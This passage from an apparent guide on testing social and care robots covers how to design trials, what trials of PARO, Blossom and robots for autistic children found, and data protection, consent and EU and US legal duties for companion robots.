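The team should measure the outcome again after the sessions end. Only six of the 27 trials that Robinson and colleagues reviewed did so, and none waited longer than 12 weeks. Kim and Jeon recommend follow-ups at three, six and twelve months. This doesn't apply to a robot that distracts a child during a single injection, because its novelty may be part of why it works.

### Count everyone who leaves, and every harm

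People who dislike a robot tend to stop using it, so counting only those who remain makes it look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 residents get the robot, 60 finish the study and 45 of those are calmer. Another 100 get usual care, 90 finish and 45 are calmer. Among those who finished, 75% of the robot group are calmer, compared with 50% of the usual-care group. If the team includes everyone who started and counts those who left as not improved, the figure is 45% for both groups.

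Kuta and colleagues used intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they finished. They chose it because only 39% of the therapy chatbot's group completed all the sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. On depression, the therapy chatbot did very slightly better than ChatGPT in this analysis, but very slightly worse among people who had completed the study.

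Long studies lose even more people. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI answered a first survey, but only 439 answered another about a year later. Of these, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers kept them in the main analysis with their use recorded as zero, repeated the analysis without them, and adjusted statistically for who tended to reply. None of these steps can show what happened to the 743 people who did not answer the second survey.

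The team should list possible harms in advance too, such as trips over the robot, distress when someone takes it away, and fewer family visits. A small trial can easily miss a rare one. If none of 81 residents has a serious fall because of the robot, the true risk could still be as high as about 3.7%. (A handy rule for zero events is to divide three by the number of people.)

### Work out how many people the study needs

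The number depends on the smallest effect the team wants to be able to detect. For two equal groups, the standard approximation is:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ g² ≈ 15.7 ÷ g²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size g. The 2 is there because both groups' averages are uncertain.

Halving the effect a test must detect quadruples the number of people it needs. The team needs about 81 people per group to detect g = 0.44, the effect ChatGPT had compared with no intervention, and about 392 per group to detect a small effect of g = 0.20.

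Many robot trials are much smaller. The median trial had 34 people in Robinson and colleagues' review and 62 in Kim and Jeon's. A trial with 62 people split evenly into two groups has 80% power only for effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. If a trial this small finds a significant benefit, its estimate of that benefit is probably too large, because a modest result would not have reached significance.

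A robot in the lounge affects everyone there, so researchers often randomise whole homes. Because residents of one home share staff, food and routines, their results are similar and each extra resident adds less information. To allow for this, the team multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of residents per home and ρ is the within-home correlation. With 15 residents per home and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7. The team then needs about 666 people per group (45 homes) to detect g = 0.20, or about 138 (ten homes) to detect g = 0.44.

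The published plan *Pragmatic cluster randomised controlled trial of facilitated family case conferencing* applied the same calculation to 15 residents per home, a correlation of 0.05 and an effect of half a standard deviation, which gave eight homes per group. The researchers planned to recruit 17 residents per home and two spare homes per group in case people or managers dropped out.

Assuming a correlation of 0.05 can be too optimistic. *Non-pharmacological, psychosocial MAKS-s intervention for people with severe dementia in nursing homes* reports correlations across 26 German homes of 0.02 for daily living skills, 0.08 for neuropsychiatric symptoms such as agitation, and 0.14 for quality of life. At 0.14 the factor is almost 3, and the team needs about 240 people instead of 138. If the team doesn't know the correlation, it should calculate the sample size for several values. *Collaborative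 approach to Optimise MEdication use for Older people in Nursing homes* does this, and its total for one outcome ranges from 502 to 3,175 residents.

### Read both intervals

A buyer will often have a review that combines many trials. The review may give two ranges around the average effect, and the buyer can easily mistake the narrower one for a guarantee.

Suppose 16 trials of similar robots give an average g of 0.30. Each trial's estimate has a standard error of 0.20, which is its typical error from chance. The true effect also varies between settings, with a standard deviation of 0.25, because staff, residents and routines differ. The standard error of the average is then √((0.25² + 0.20²) ÷ 16), or 0.08. Going about two standard errors either way gives:

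95% confidence interval: 0.30 ± 2 × 0.08, or 0.14 to 0.46

95% prediction interval: 0.30 ± 2 × √(0.25² + 0.08²), or −0.22 to 0.82

The confidence interval is for the average effect across settings, which is very probably positive. The prediction interval is the range in which the true effect in a new setting, such as the buyer's home, should fall, and it includes zero and some harm. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one new home in eight would do worse with the robot than without it.

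Running 64 such trials instead of 16 would narrow the confidence interval to between 0.22 and 0.38, but the prediction interval would hardly change, because the homes would still differ. When the prediction interval is wide, a buyer should look for trials in homes like their own, or rent a few robots and measure agitation before committing.

### Watch the robot in use and talk to people

Even a perfect trial gives only an average difference and little evidence of why it arose. Meng and colleagues' 74 interviews with guardians suggest one reason. A boy who could answer the robot's questions about emotions seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried. A designer could address this, perhaps by having the robot send the child to show a parent what he has learned.

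Observers can also find that staff keep the robot in a cupboard, or that residents grow calm when the carer sits down, before she switches it on. Records of use help check people's memories. In the six-week home study of DART, Kian and colleagues logged when each robot's power went on or off and when students changed the settings, then interviewed the students about how the exercises fitted into their routines. Qrobot had no such logs, so Meng and colleagues had to rely on guardians' accounts of its use.

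None of this can replace the comparison group. A daughter may believe that the robot has calmed her father, but she can't know how he would have been without it.

### Keep testing after launch

A trial provides evidence about the version people used, and that version may change before the trial ends. Free users in Kuta and colleagues' ChatGPT group started with GPT-4o and moved automatically to a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, when they reached their message limit. A team that controls its own software should freeze it during the trial, except for urgent safety fixes, and record which version each person used.

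Results can also drift without an update. Trained staff leave, residents' dementia progresses, and sessions get shorter. The home could repeat the agitation scale every three months and compare the scores with the records of use. But agitation may worsen as dementia does, so a rising score doesn't prove that the robot has stopped helping. A company that supplies homes in stages, in random order, can compare homes that already have the robot with homes still waiting for it.

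How much retesting an update needs depends on whether it changes anything that could have caused the benefit or a harm. A battery fix needs only ordinary engineering tests. A new language model affects every reply, so the company should first run it on a stored set of difficult conversations and have people check the answers. It could then give the update to half the homes, chosen at random, and compare agitation in the two groups. The company shouldn't judge the results too early, since research cited in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) found that novelty effects are strongest just after a system is introduced or modified.

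A new trial is necessary when the robot gets a new purpose or a different group of users, such as people who live alone with no carer to step in. It is also necessary when an update replaces whatever probably produced the benefit. For instance, the 15-day trial of Blossom with GPT-3.5 is only indirect evidence about DART, which uses a different model and different exercises.

The cost makes this test hard to repeat often. Showing that a new version is no more than 0.2 standard deviations worse than the old one takes about 392 people per group, and more if whole homes are assigned to each version. A small company can't do that every month, but it could save its larger changes for one release a year and test that release properly. A buyer could ask for a contract that lets the home keep the tested version until the next yearly release.

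## What trials with older people, autistic children and students have found

### PARO in care homes

A care home thinking of buying PARO can learn most from an Australian trial that compared the robotic seal with the same seal switched off. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 28 homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, to three groups: nine homes got PARO, ten got PARO with its robotic features disabled, and nine continued usual care.

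In the first two groups, each resident had the seal for 15 minutes on three afternoons a week for ten weeks. A research assistant handed it over with a few scripted words, left, and came back to collect it. In earlier studies someone had encouraged people to play with PARO, so it was unclear how much of the benefit came from the human company. The researchers filmed residents before and during some of the sessions and coded how long they looked at the seal, talked, showed pleasure or seemed agitated. Care staff also filled in a questionnaire about each resident's agitation over the previous two weeks.

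Residents looked at PARO more when it was switched on, by 0.61 standard deviations, and talked more, by 0.29. But over the ten weeks, the switched-on seal did no better than the switched-off one on mood or agitation. Compared with usual care, PARO slightly increased pleasure, by 0.20 standard deviations, and slightly reduced the agitation visible on video, by 0.12. The staff questionnaire showed no significant difference in agitation between any of the groups.

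The trial doesn't show whether PARO or the switched-off seal reduces agitation more. On the videos, PARO was significantly better than usual care and the switched-off seal was not, but that doesn't establish that the robotics made the difference. In the direct comparison, the two seals differed by only 1.28 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.21 points in PARO's favour to 1.66 points against it.

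Some of the pleasure came from novelty, so a home that tried PARO for only a week would have overestimated its benefit. In the first week, residents with a working PARO showed more pleasure than those with a switched-off one (0.59 standard deviations), but by the fifth week the difference was no longer significant. PARO's advantage over usual care shrank from 0.78 in week one to 0.60 in week five and 0.35 in week ten. Five weeks after the sessions ended, there was no sign of a lasting benefit.

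The PARO group also showed more anger than the usual-care group in weeks one and five. The videos suggested that a few residents were annoyed because the session had interrupted them, because other people kept handling the seal, or because the assistant took it away. None of them seemed angry with the seal itself, but Moyle and colleagues still count the anger as a possible harm.

The trial's weakest measure is the staff questionnaire. Many care staff left it blank or half finished, and the researchers filled the gaps with each resident's last recorded score, so the analysis would have missed residents who became calmer after that score. Each video coder worked on only one of the three groups, so a strict coder in one group and a lenient one in another could create a false difference between them, although checks on the coders found almost perfect agreement (a kappa of 0.95).

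Moyle and colleagues conclude that a home with limited resources may do well with a soft toy, and that PARO should be used when staff are busy, not to replace them. The first conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because the "toy" in this trial was a PARO, with the same fur and the weight of a newborn baby. A light toy from a shop might comfort people less.

Averages can also hide people who benefit. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technology for dementia, describes an analysis in which residents with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from PARO. It recommended using PARO only for people with low or moderate agitation. By contrast, Kim and Jeon report that a Norwegian trial of group sessions led by trained nurses found a benefit to quality of life only among residents with severe dementia. Perhaps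 people with severe dementia need someone to help them take an interest in PARO, but both findings come from subgroups and either could be due to chance.

### More sessions with the seal

The Australian trial offered everyone who had PARO the same number of sessions. Inoue and colleagues tested whether more sessions help. In six Japanese group homes, staff put PARO on a table in the day room for an hour, either once or three times a week, for a month. Four or five residents shared each seal. Staff announced its arrival and then stepped in only if someone monopolised it. The analysis covered 85 residents, 53 with one session a week and 32 with three.

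Care workers scored 12 symptoms, such as aggression, anxiety and disturbed sleep, before and after the month, rating both their severity and the burden on carers. The burden score fell from 5.8 to 3.0 in the homes with three sessions and rose from 9.5 to 10.0 in the homes with one. The difference between these changes was 3.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.3). Severity also improved by 2.0 points more with three sessions, but the interval ran from 4.1 points better to 0.15 points worse.

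Inoue and colleagues call the severity result clinically meaningful and think a larger sample would have confirmed it. They had planned for 147 people, but the pandemic stopped the trial in March 2020 and left it with 59% power. They may be right, but a larger trial could equally have found a smaller effect or none.

The burden result also needs caution, because the care workers who gave the scores knew how often their home had PARO sessions, and burden depends partly on how they felt. The homes with three sessions also started with much lower scores, which suggests that randomly assigning only six homes did not produce similar groups. PARO's developer, Takanori Shibata, co-wrote the paper but took no part in choosing the homes or in collecting and analysing the data.

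Every home in the trial had PARO. The researchers left out an untreated group because they considered the seal's benefits well established, which is a generous reading of the Australian results. They also excluded residents who disliked it. The trial can therefore help a home that already owns a PARO decide how often to use it, but not help another home decide whether to buy one.

### PARO in hospital

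People with dementia often find hospital distressing, and an hour of calm there is worthwhile even if the effect doesn't last. In a conference abstract, *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023) compared PARO with human attention. The patients had dementia, delirium (sudden confusion) or both, and their average age was almost 84. Forty-five had two one-hour visits with PARO, and 42 spent the same amount of time with a research assistant.

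Both groups started with agitation scores of a little over 9. After 20 minutes the average was 3.9 with PARO and 7.0 with the assistant, a significant difference. The PARO group stayed calmer for the rest of the hour, but the difference was not significant. Pain scores on the first day were lower with PARO at 20 minutes (1.6 against 2.3) and at 60 minutes (0.9 against 1.8). The benefits did not persist on the second day.

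This is a harder test than a comparison with usual care, because the other patients had company too. It is encouraging that a robot did better than a person for 20 minutes. But the researchers measured two outcomes several times on each of two days, which made a chance difference more likely. The effect also faded, as the pleasure scores did in Australia. A short effect might be enough for a patient who is frightened while waiting for a scan.

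### ElliQ and life at home

There is much less trial evidence on people living in their own homes, where ElliQ's makers expect it to be used. UTMB (2026), a medical university in Texas, announced in October that it was recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks. The study has no results yet.

The same announcement says that, according to ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, 95% of participants in its programme reported less loneliness and 75% felt more socially connected. The university describes the first figure as "demonstrating its effectiveness", but it doesn't, because people often sign up for a companion when they are at their loneliest, and some would have felt better a few months later without one. Those who gave up on the device may not have answered the survey. At least a fifth of the participants apparently felt less lonely without feeling more connected,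 which could happen if ElliQ kept them company but didn't bring them closer to other people.

The Texas study will probably be more useful for learning how ElliQ fits into people's days than for measuring loneliness, since the announcement doesn't mention a comparison group. Melissa Morrow, who leads the study, wants to know what people use, what they ignore and why, and says she would also count a poor fit with someone's life as a finding.

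A trial of a robotic pet gives some reason for doubt. According to Kim and Jeon, Pollak and colleagues tested the pet with 220 older people living in the community and found no significant effect on social frailty, physical frailty or depression. ElliQ might do better because, unlike the pet, it can start conversations and remind people about appointments, but its maker's survey can't show that it does.

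### Autistic children: as good as standard therapy

The DREAM project, whose robot proposed actions that a therapist could overrule, led to two randomised trials. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compared robot-assisted therapy with standard therapy for imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (attending to the same thing as someone else).

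In the first trial, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 attended 12 sessions in clinics, two a week. In the second, 63 children with an average age of 5.9 had five sessions with a simpler, portable set-up that could work in a school or at home. In both trials, David and colleagues found that the robot and standard therapy produced equivalent results. In the first, the children were also significantly more engaged with the robot.

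If the 69 children were split evenly, a simple comparison of the two groups would have a margin of error of almost half a standard deviation either way. Adjusting for each child's starting level can narrow this, but a trial of this size could still produce "equivalent" results despite a moderate difference in either direction.

The children who worked with the robot paid more attention, but after 12 sessions they had learned about as much as the others. A clinic therefore shouldn't assume that a more attentive child is making faster progress. Engagement might still help over a year, if children who enjoy therapy are less likely to drop out, and it could make the therapist's work easier.

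The robot might not save the clinic money either. Byford points out in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* that a human therapist supervised the sessions. The practical case for the robot is stronger if the portable version lets a school offer therapy it couldn't otherwise provide, which would depend on who supervises it there.

Neither trial had an untreated group. If standard therapy works, a robot that matches it works too, but the two groups would also have similar results if neither therapy had any effect and the children had simply grown a little older.

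### A live dog, a robot dog and no dog

Van Der Steen and colleagues did include an untreated group, and their results show why this matters. They studied 65 children aged seven to 16, 31 of them autistic and 34 with Down syndrome. Twenty-four children worked with a live dog, 21 worked with CHiP, a toy robot dog about 30 centimetres long, and 20 waited without treatment. In five weekly 45-minute sessions, the treated children practised recognising feelings, giving commands and leading the dog round an obstacle course they had built.

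Parents rated six social and emotional skills, and the robot group did not improve significantly more than the untreated group on any of them. Without that comparison, the robot dog would have appeared to work, because average scores rose on all six skills in every group, including the one that had no sessions. On a five-point scale for understanding social situations, for instance, the robot group went from 2.66 to 2.96 and the untreated group from 2.72 to 2.99.

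The evidence for the live dog's advantage is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports significantly greater improvement in emotional attunement, such as comforting someone who is sad, and in controlling emotions. In the main analysis, only the first result was significant and the second was borderline. On both scales, a model that let the groups improve at different rates didn't fit the data significantly better than one with the same rate for every group. A separate analysis of how much each child changed did favour the live dog for controlling emotions. Parents who knew which group their child was in provided all of these scores, using a questionnaire that the researchers had written for the study.

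Van Der Steen and colleagues suggest that a robot dog could be a promising alternative for children who are allergic to dogs or afraid of them. Their results give little support for this, because the robot did no better than waiting, but they don't rule it out. Only 11 of the children with the robot were autistic, they had only five sessions, and the robot, CHiP, is a fairly simple toy that can sit, bark, dance and chase a ball.

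Other trials suggest that robots can teach autistic children specific skills. Among the five that Kim and Jeon combined, one found that a robot improved children's use of gestures and another that it improved joint attention, each by just over one standard deviation. But a trial that used a broad rating scale for autism found no significant advantage, and in another, eye contact improved about as much with a therapist as with a robot. Kim and Jeon consider it an open question whether the skills children learn with a robot carry over to their interactions with people.

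### Students: the worksheet did best

Kian and colleagues used a more demanding comparison in their 15-day student trial of the therapy robot Blossom. They gave 14 students the robot, 12 a text chatbot that used the same language model, and 12 a web page with the questions from an ordinary therapy worksheet. The exercises were compulsory for eight days, then optional.

The students filled in a 45-item questionnaire about general psychological distress on the first and last days. They rated their anxiety before and after each session, and rated the system's usability out of 100 on the third day.

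| | Robot | Chatbot | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in distress over 15 days, in points | 8.8 | 1.7 | 17.8 |
| Compulsory days on which anxiety fell significantly during the session | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Average number of optional days used, out of 7 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Average usability rating | 76 | 76 | 69 |

Distress fell significantly with the robot (by 0.60 standard deviations) and the worksheet (1.22), but not with the chatbot. The worksheet had the lowest usability rating and the fewest optional sessions, and no single session with it reduced anxiety significantly, yet its users' distress fell the most. A team choosing between the three by usability, voluntary use or how students felt right after a session would have dropped the worksheet.

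These are changes within each group, which are weaker evidence than a difference between groups. Calculations from the published figures put the worksheet 9 points ahead of the robot (95% confidence interval roughly −3 to 21) and the robot 7 points ahead of the chatbot (about −8 to 22). Only the interval for the worksheet's lead over the chatbot excludes zero, and barely (about 1 to 32). Correcting for the three comparisons would widen that interval to include zero.

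The chatbot group may also have had less distress to reduce. They started at about 54 points, compared with 67 for the robot group and 64 for the worksheet group. Kian and colleagues note that this difference wasn't statistically significant and think it unlikely to explain the results. But with a dozen people in a group, a difference of more than ten points can easily be statistically insignificant and still matter.

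Counting the days on which anxiety fell makes the robot look better than the chatbot, but this may be misleading because the chatbot's users were significantly less anxious than the robot's before their first session. When the researchers allowed for how anxious students were at the start of each session, students finished about 6 points less anxious with the robot than with the worksheet, and about 7 points less anxious with the chatbot than with the worksheet. On this evidence, the robot's body and voice added nothing to the immediate relief. Some students were also nervous about using a robot at first, so the robot may have caused some of the anxiety it later relieved.

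Every group received exercises, so the trial can't show how much distress would have fallen without them. It ran during the last two weeks of term, when students' stress can change quickly as they hand in work and sit exams.

Even with these doubts, the worksheet result should worry anyone who wants to build a therapy robot. Worksheets are cheap, therapists already use them, and they can't give bad advice when no therapist is present. A robot that costs a few hundred dollars should be better than a worksheet in some way that matters, but in this trial it didn't reduce distress any more than the worksheet did.

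One possible explanation is that the worksheet asked every question in order and left students to find their own answers. One student said that after writing something illogical, "I could catch myself". The language model sometimes strayed from the exercise, and it could supply a comforting thought before the student had found one. This explanation fits the idea that therapy homework works through practice, but the study did not measure how hard students were thinking.

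Supporters of the robot can reasonably reply that a worksheet helps only people who use it, and many patients never do their therapy homework. These students had to use the worksheet for eight days and were paid $150 for taking part. When it became optional, they used it about once in a week. The robot's users said that seeing it on the desk reminded them to practise, but they used it on only two of the seven optional days, fewer than the chatbot's users did. The differences between the groups were not significant.

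After a session, the robot and the chatbot also seemed to have a larger advantage over the worksheet among students who usually started out more anxious than among calmer students. Patients who need therapy for anxiety are closer to the anxious group. A newer language model that kept to the exercise might also narrow the gap.

The obvious next version would combine the robot with the worksheet. Blossom could greet the student, ask her to fill in the worksheet, wait quietly while she wrote and offer help only if she got stuck. A trial could test whether the robot is needed by comparing this version with the same worksheet and a daily text message.

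### Thirty-four trials together

Small trials can miss real effects, so researchers combine their results. Kim and Jeon found 34 randomised trials of care robots, with 2,476 participants in 17 countries. The trials were published between 2015 and 2024 and include only one of those described in detail above, the Australian trial. Twenty had data that could be used in at least one of seven combined results. In this table, a positive g favours the robots.

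| Outcome | Trials | Average g | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 | −0.42 to 1.30 |
| Agitation | 4 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 | −0.26 to 0.89 |
| Depression | 7 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 | −0.36 to 0.76 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 | −0.86 to 1.16 |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 0.53 | −0.48 to 1.53 | −1.57 to 2.62 |
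| Social and communication skills | 5 | 0.45 | −0.52 to 1.42 | −1.66 to 2.56 |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 | −1.11 to 1.47 |

All seven averages favour the robots, but only the one for symptoms of dementia, such as agitation, anxiety and delusions, is statistically significant. Every prediction interval includes zero, so a home that buys a robot can't count on any of these benefits.

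When Kim and Jeon recalculated the one significant result six times, leaving out a different trial each time, it stayed significant only once. In one of the six trials, Petersen and colleagues report in their abstract that scores for anxiety and depression increased with PARO, but in their conclusion that anxiety fell. Kim and Jeon assumed that the conclusion was right. Without that trial, the average drops to 0.40 and is no longer significant (p = 0.10).

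The first two rows of the table also overlap. For three trials, including the Australian one, the review used the same scale in both rows, so the agitation result adds little separate support to the result above it. For the Australian trial, the review's agitation result also compares PARO with usual care rather than with the switched-off seal. Even a solid average benefit would not show whether the robotics were necessary.

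Kim and Jeon rated the certainty of the evidence as low for neuropsychiatric symptoms and very low for every other outcome. None of the 34 trials had a low overall risk of bias. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine clinical use of the robots, and that robots should add to human care instead of replacing it, with a trained person running the sessions. They say three uses deserve larger trials: calming people with moderate or severe dementia, distracting children during medical procedures, and giving autistic children structured practice alongside established therapy.

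The review also contains some errors. It gives the same agitation result, to two decimal places, for the Australian trial and for a trial of a humanoid robot in Hong Kong, but the figure belongs to the Australian trial. This doesn't show that the combined results are wrong, but a buyer who relies on a particular number should check it in the original study.

### Whether the average hides a robot that works

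The best reply to the review is that a hospital buys a particular robot for a particular purpose, and combining trials of unlike robots can hide one that works. The average effect on headaches across trials of every pill in a pharmacy would be poor, even though aspirin works.

The row for stress and pain shows how serious this problem can be. In one trial, the humanoid NAO kept children company in an emergency department, and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol fell by 2.36 standard deviations more than in the comparison group. In another, a robot modestly reduced children's distress while a nurse put in a drip. The row also includes healthy children whose mood after a stressful task got worse with a robot, and older people living at home with a robotic pet. The average of 0.53 doesn't describe any of these situations. Similarly, the row for cognitive function combines dementia with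 stroke patients who had stopped noticing one side of their surroundings. A robot helped the stroke patients considerably (g = 1.13), while three trials with older people found no significant effect on general cognition.

Each row has only four to seven trials, most of them small, so the prediction intervals would be wide even if the robots worked fairly consistently, and their width is not evidence that robots don't help.

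This reply is right about stress and pain, but it is weaker where the trials were alike. All four trials in the agitation row gave PARO to people with dementia, and their results varied much less, but the average effect was still not significant. The five trials of social skills all involved autistic children, and their average effect could be anything from a moderate harm to a very large benefit. Separating the robots removes one source of confusion but leaves even fewer people in each comparison.

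Selecting the robots with the best results after the trials can be misleading, because some robots that have no effect on people will produce impressive results by chance. Researchers need to test a promising result again in a preregistered trial with the same robot and the same kind of people.

Bradwell and colleagues tested the cheap robotic pet Joy for All in care homes for four months. Residents' neuropsychiatric symptoms improved by 1.05 standard deviations more with the pet than without it, the largest effect in that row of the table. The pet is a good candidate for a second trial, which should give some of the homes the same pet with its batteries removed.

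## Protecting users: personal data, attachment and the end of a service

A robot that someone buys may stay in their home for years without the consent form, end date and researchers on call that a trial would provide. It can record people who never agreed to be recorded, and it can suddenly stop working after its owner has come to rely on it because its maker has run out of money. Engineers can prevent much of this harm, mostly through decisions they make before anyone buys the robot.

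### What a home robot records

A conversation can pass through several computers. Embodied, the company that made the children's robot Moxie, told parents that the robot processed video itself and never transmitted it. However, Moxie sent encrypted audio to a cloud provider, whose software converted the speech to text and returned it so that Moxie could reply. Embodied said that neither company stored the recordings. That was sensible, but a transcript of a child's worries can be as private as a recording, so a team needs a storage limit for text as well.

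Processing data on the robot gives the best protection, because the company never receives data that it could leak. This suits small tasks, such as detecting whether anyone is in the room. Open conversation usually needs a language model too large for the robot's own computer, so some of what people say has to be sent outside the home. The team can still send text instead of audio, and remove names and addresses before sending it.

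For a companion robot in the flat of an older woman who lives alone, the team might start with a list like this.

| Data | Who else it may concern | A cautious default |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Visitors, carers, anyone at the door | Detect presence on the robot and discard the image at once |
| Speech | Anyone in the room | Keep no audio |
| Notes from conversations | The relatives and friends she talks about | Let her hear each note and delete it |
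| Medicine log | Her nurse | Share it only with people she has named |
| Times of use | Relatives who could tell when she sleeps | Keep daily totals, not exact times |

ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, has published a code of ethics that covers some of these issues. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it in full. The code commits the company to sharing a user's data only with explicit and specific permission. ElliQ should also avoid mentioning medicines when the user has a guest.

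That rule protects the owner from her guest, but the guest also needs protection from the robot. A friend who drops in to talk about her divorce hasn't agreed to let it keep notes on what she says. The robot could stop saving notes whenever it hears a second voice, but it might need to store a voiceprint of its owner to tell the voices apart. A large "visitor" button that turns off the microphone needs no extra data, though somebody has to remember to press it.

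The ElliQ team also discussed whether a relative who pays for the robot should have a claim on its data, and decided that control belongs to the user. If a carer suggests a goal, such as a daily walk, ElliQ must get the user's agreement before promoting it. The paper is good evidence of what the company intends, but it analyses company documents, not recordings of ElliQ in use, and two of its seven authors work for Intuition Robotics, one as chief executive. A buyer could check the practice by logging in as a relative and seeing what data is visible.

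### Consent when memory fails

A woman who agrees in March to let the robot keep notes may not remember in November that it does. Her agreement is still evidence of what she wanted, but she can't withdraw consent she has forgotten giving. European data protection law requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. For her, that means a control on the robot itself that she can see and use without a password.

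The robot can renew consent by showing her what she is agreeing to, for example by playing back one of its notes and asking whether it should go on keeping them. If it asked every day, she would soon say yes automatically, so the team could have it ask every three months, and also whenever a new function is added or her memory clearly worsens. Someone she trusts should be present, since a robot cannot reliably judge whether she has understood.

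If she doesn't answer, or can't say in her own words what information the robot keeps, it should work without keeping notes. It would still play music and announce her medicines, because she has little real choice if refusing recording means losing her reminders. Her objection should count even when she can't explain it. If she keeps turning the robot to face the wall, the carers should treat that as a refusal. Someone with legal authority to act for her may be able to permit a medicine log, but the software shouldn't let that person switch on a bedroom camera she refused while she was well.

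### When the owner dies

Clara Xie, the doctoral student studying this question with older people in Manitoba, told Sweatman in October 2026, "We don't know the answers". Her participants may want things that designers haven't thought of, but robots already in people's homes need some rule in the meantime.

Relatives can have good reasons for wanting the data. A son might treasure the stories his mother told the robot about her childhood, but she may also have told it things she didn't want him to hear, such as what she thought of his wife. The EU's general data protection law doesn't cover the dead, although individual countries can make their own rules, so the company can't rely on the EU law to settle what the son may hear.

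A team could let the owner decide in advance, for each kind of data, whether to delete it or leave it to a named person, and ask again at each consent review. If the owner leaves no instructions, the company could wait a couple of months in case the family needs the medicine log, then erase everything. The robot also needs a complete reset before anyone else uses it, or it might tell its next owner about the previous owner's health problems, such as a sore knee.

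### European law

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin), except for medical or safety reasons. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that, under the European Commission's guidance, software is recognising emotion if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only identifies a smile.

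WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) gives a school's use of AI to infer students' interest and attention as an example of a prohibited practice. A tutoring robot that decides from a child's face that she is bored would therefore be illegal in a European school, however accurate it was. The ban applies to inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so the robot could still offer help after three wrong answers. Engineers should leave the emotion software out of the school version instead of making it an optional setting. If they want to rely on the medical exception for therapy, a clinician should define the purpose, and the function should run only during treatment.

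A care home is a less obvious case, because a resident's lounge is also a carer's workplace. A robot that estimates a resident's mood will probably have the carer in view too. The engineer has to make sure that the software discards other faces first and analyses only the resident. If it can't do that reliably, the home shouldn't use the function. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points out that a system outside the Act's bans may still break data protection law.

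Disclosure duties have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, a company that supplies an AI system must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI. An organisation that uses emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it. The information must be clear, accessible and available by the first interaction. The full text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), allows an exception where it is obvious that people are dealing with AI. Relying on this exception is risky if some users have dementia, even for a product as unlike a person as a talking lamp. It is safer to have the robot say that it is a computer program and show the same words on its screen.

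The Act requires "deployers" of emotion recognition to notify the people exposed to it, but the term excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A daughter who turns on mood detection in her mother's flat therefore apparently has no duty to give notice, though a care home does. The engineer can fill this gap by having the robot tell the mother and any visitors that mood detection is on.

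*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) changed some of the dates in July 2026. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the date for the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI did not change. Suppliers whose systems generate synthetic speech or text and were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output so that software can identify it as artificial. A team that makes a talking robot should check whether its speech needs such a mark.

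The stricter rules for high-risk uses, including the emotion recognition that remains legal, require risk management, event logs and human oversight. They now start on 2 December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A robot designed now will probably still be on sale by then, and logging is much easier to build in at the start.

### American laws, toys and medical devices

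*I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) observes that new laws in California and New York mainly address chatbots and don't account for the stronger attachment people may form to something with a body. The laws could still cover a talking companion robot, because both concern AI that converses like a person and keeps up a relationship over time.

As enacted in 2025, New York's law requires the system to tell users at the start of an interaction that it isn't human, and to remind them at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The system need not repeat the opening notice more than once a day. California's law requires disclosure where a reasonable person could be misled, and a reminder every three hours to take a break for users known to be minors. Both states require a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis service.

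The robot therefore needs a timer that a restart doesn't reset, an age setting, and a tested crisis response. From July 2027, companies covered by California's law must report how many crisis referrals they made, so the system should count referrals without storing who was referred. Legislators are likely to keep amending such rules. If the team stores the intervals and wording in a file it can update remotely, it won't have to rebuild the software each time.

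A robot for children must also meet privacy and toy safety rules. In the United States, an online service aimed at children under 13 generally needs a parent's verifiable consent before it collects their personal data, including voice recordings. The microphones should stay off until an adult finishes setting up the robot, and parents need a way to see and delete the data the company holds. From 2030, new EU toy rules will require manufacturers to consider children's mental health as well as physical hazards such as sharp edges and small parts.

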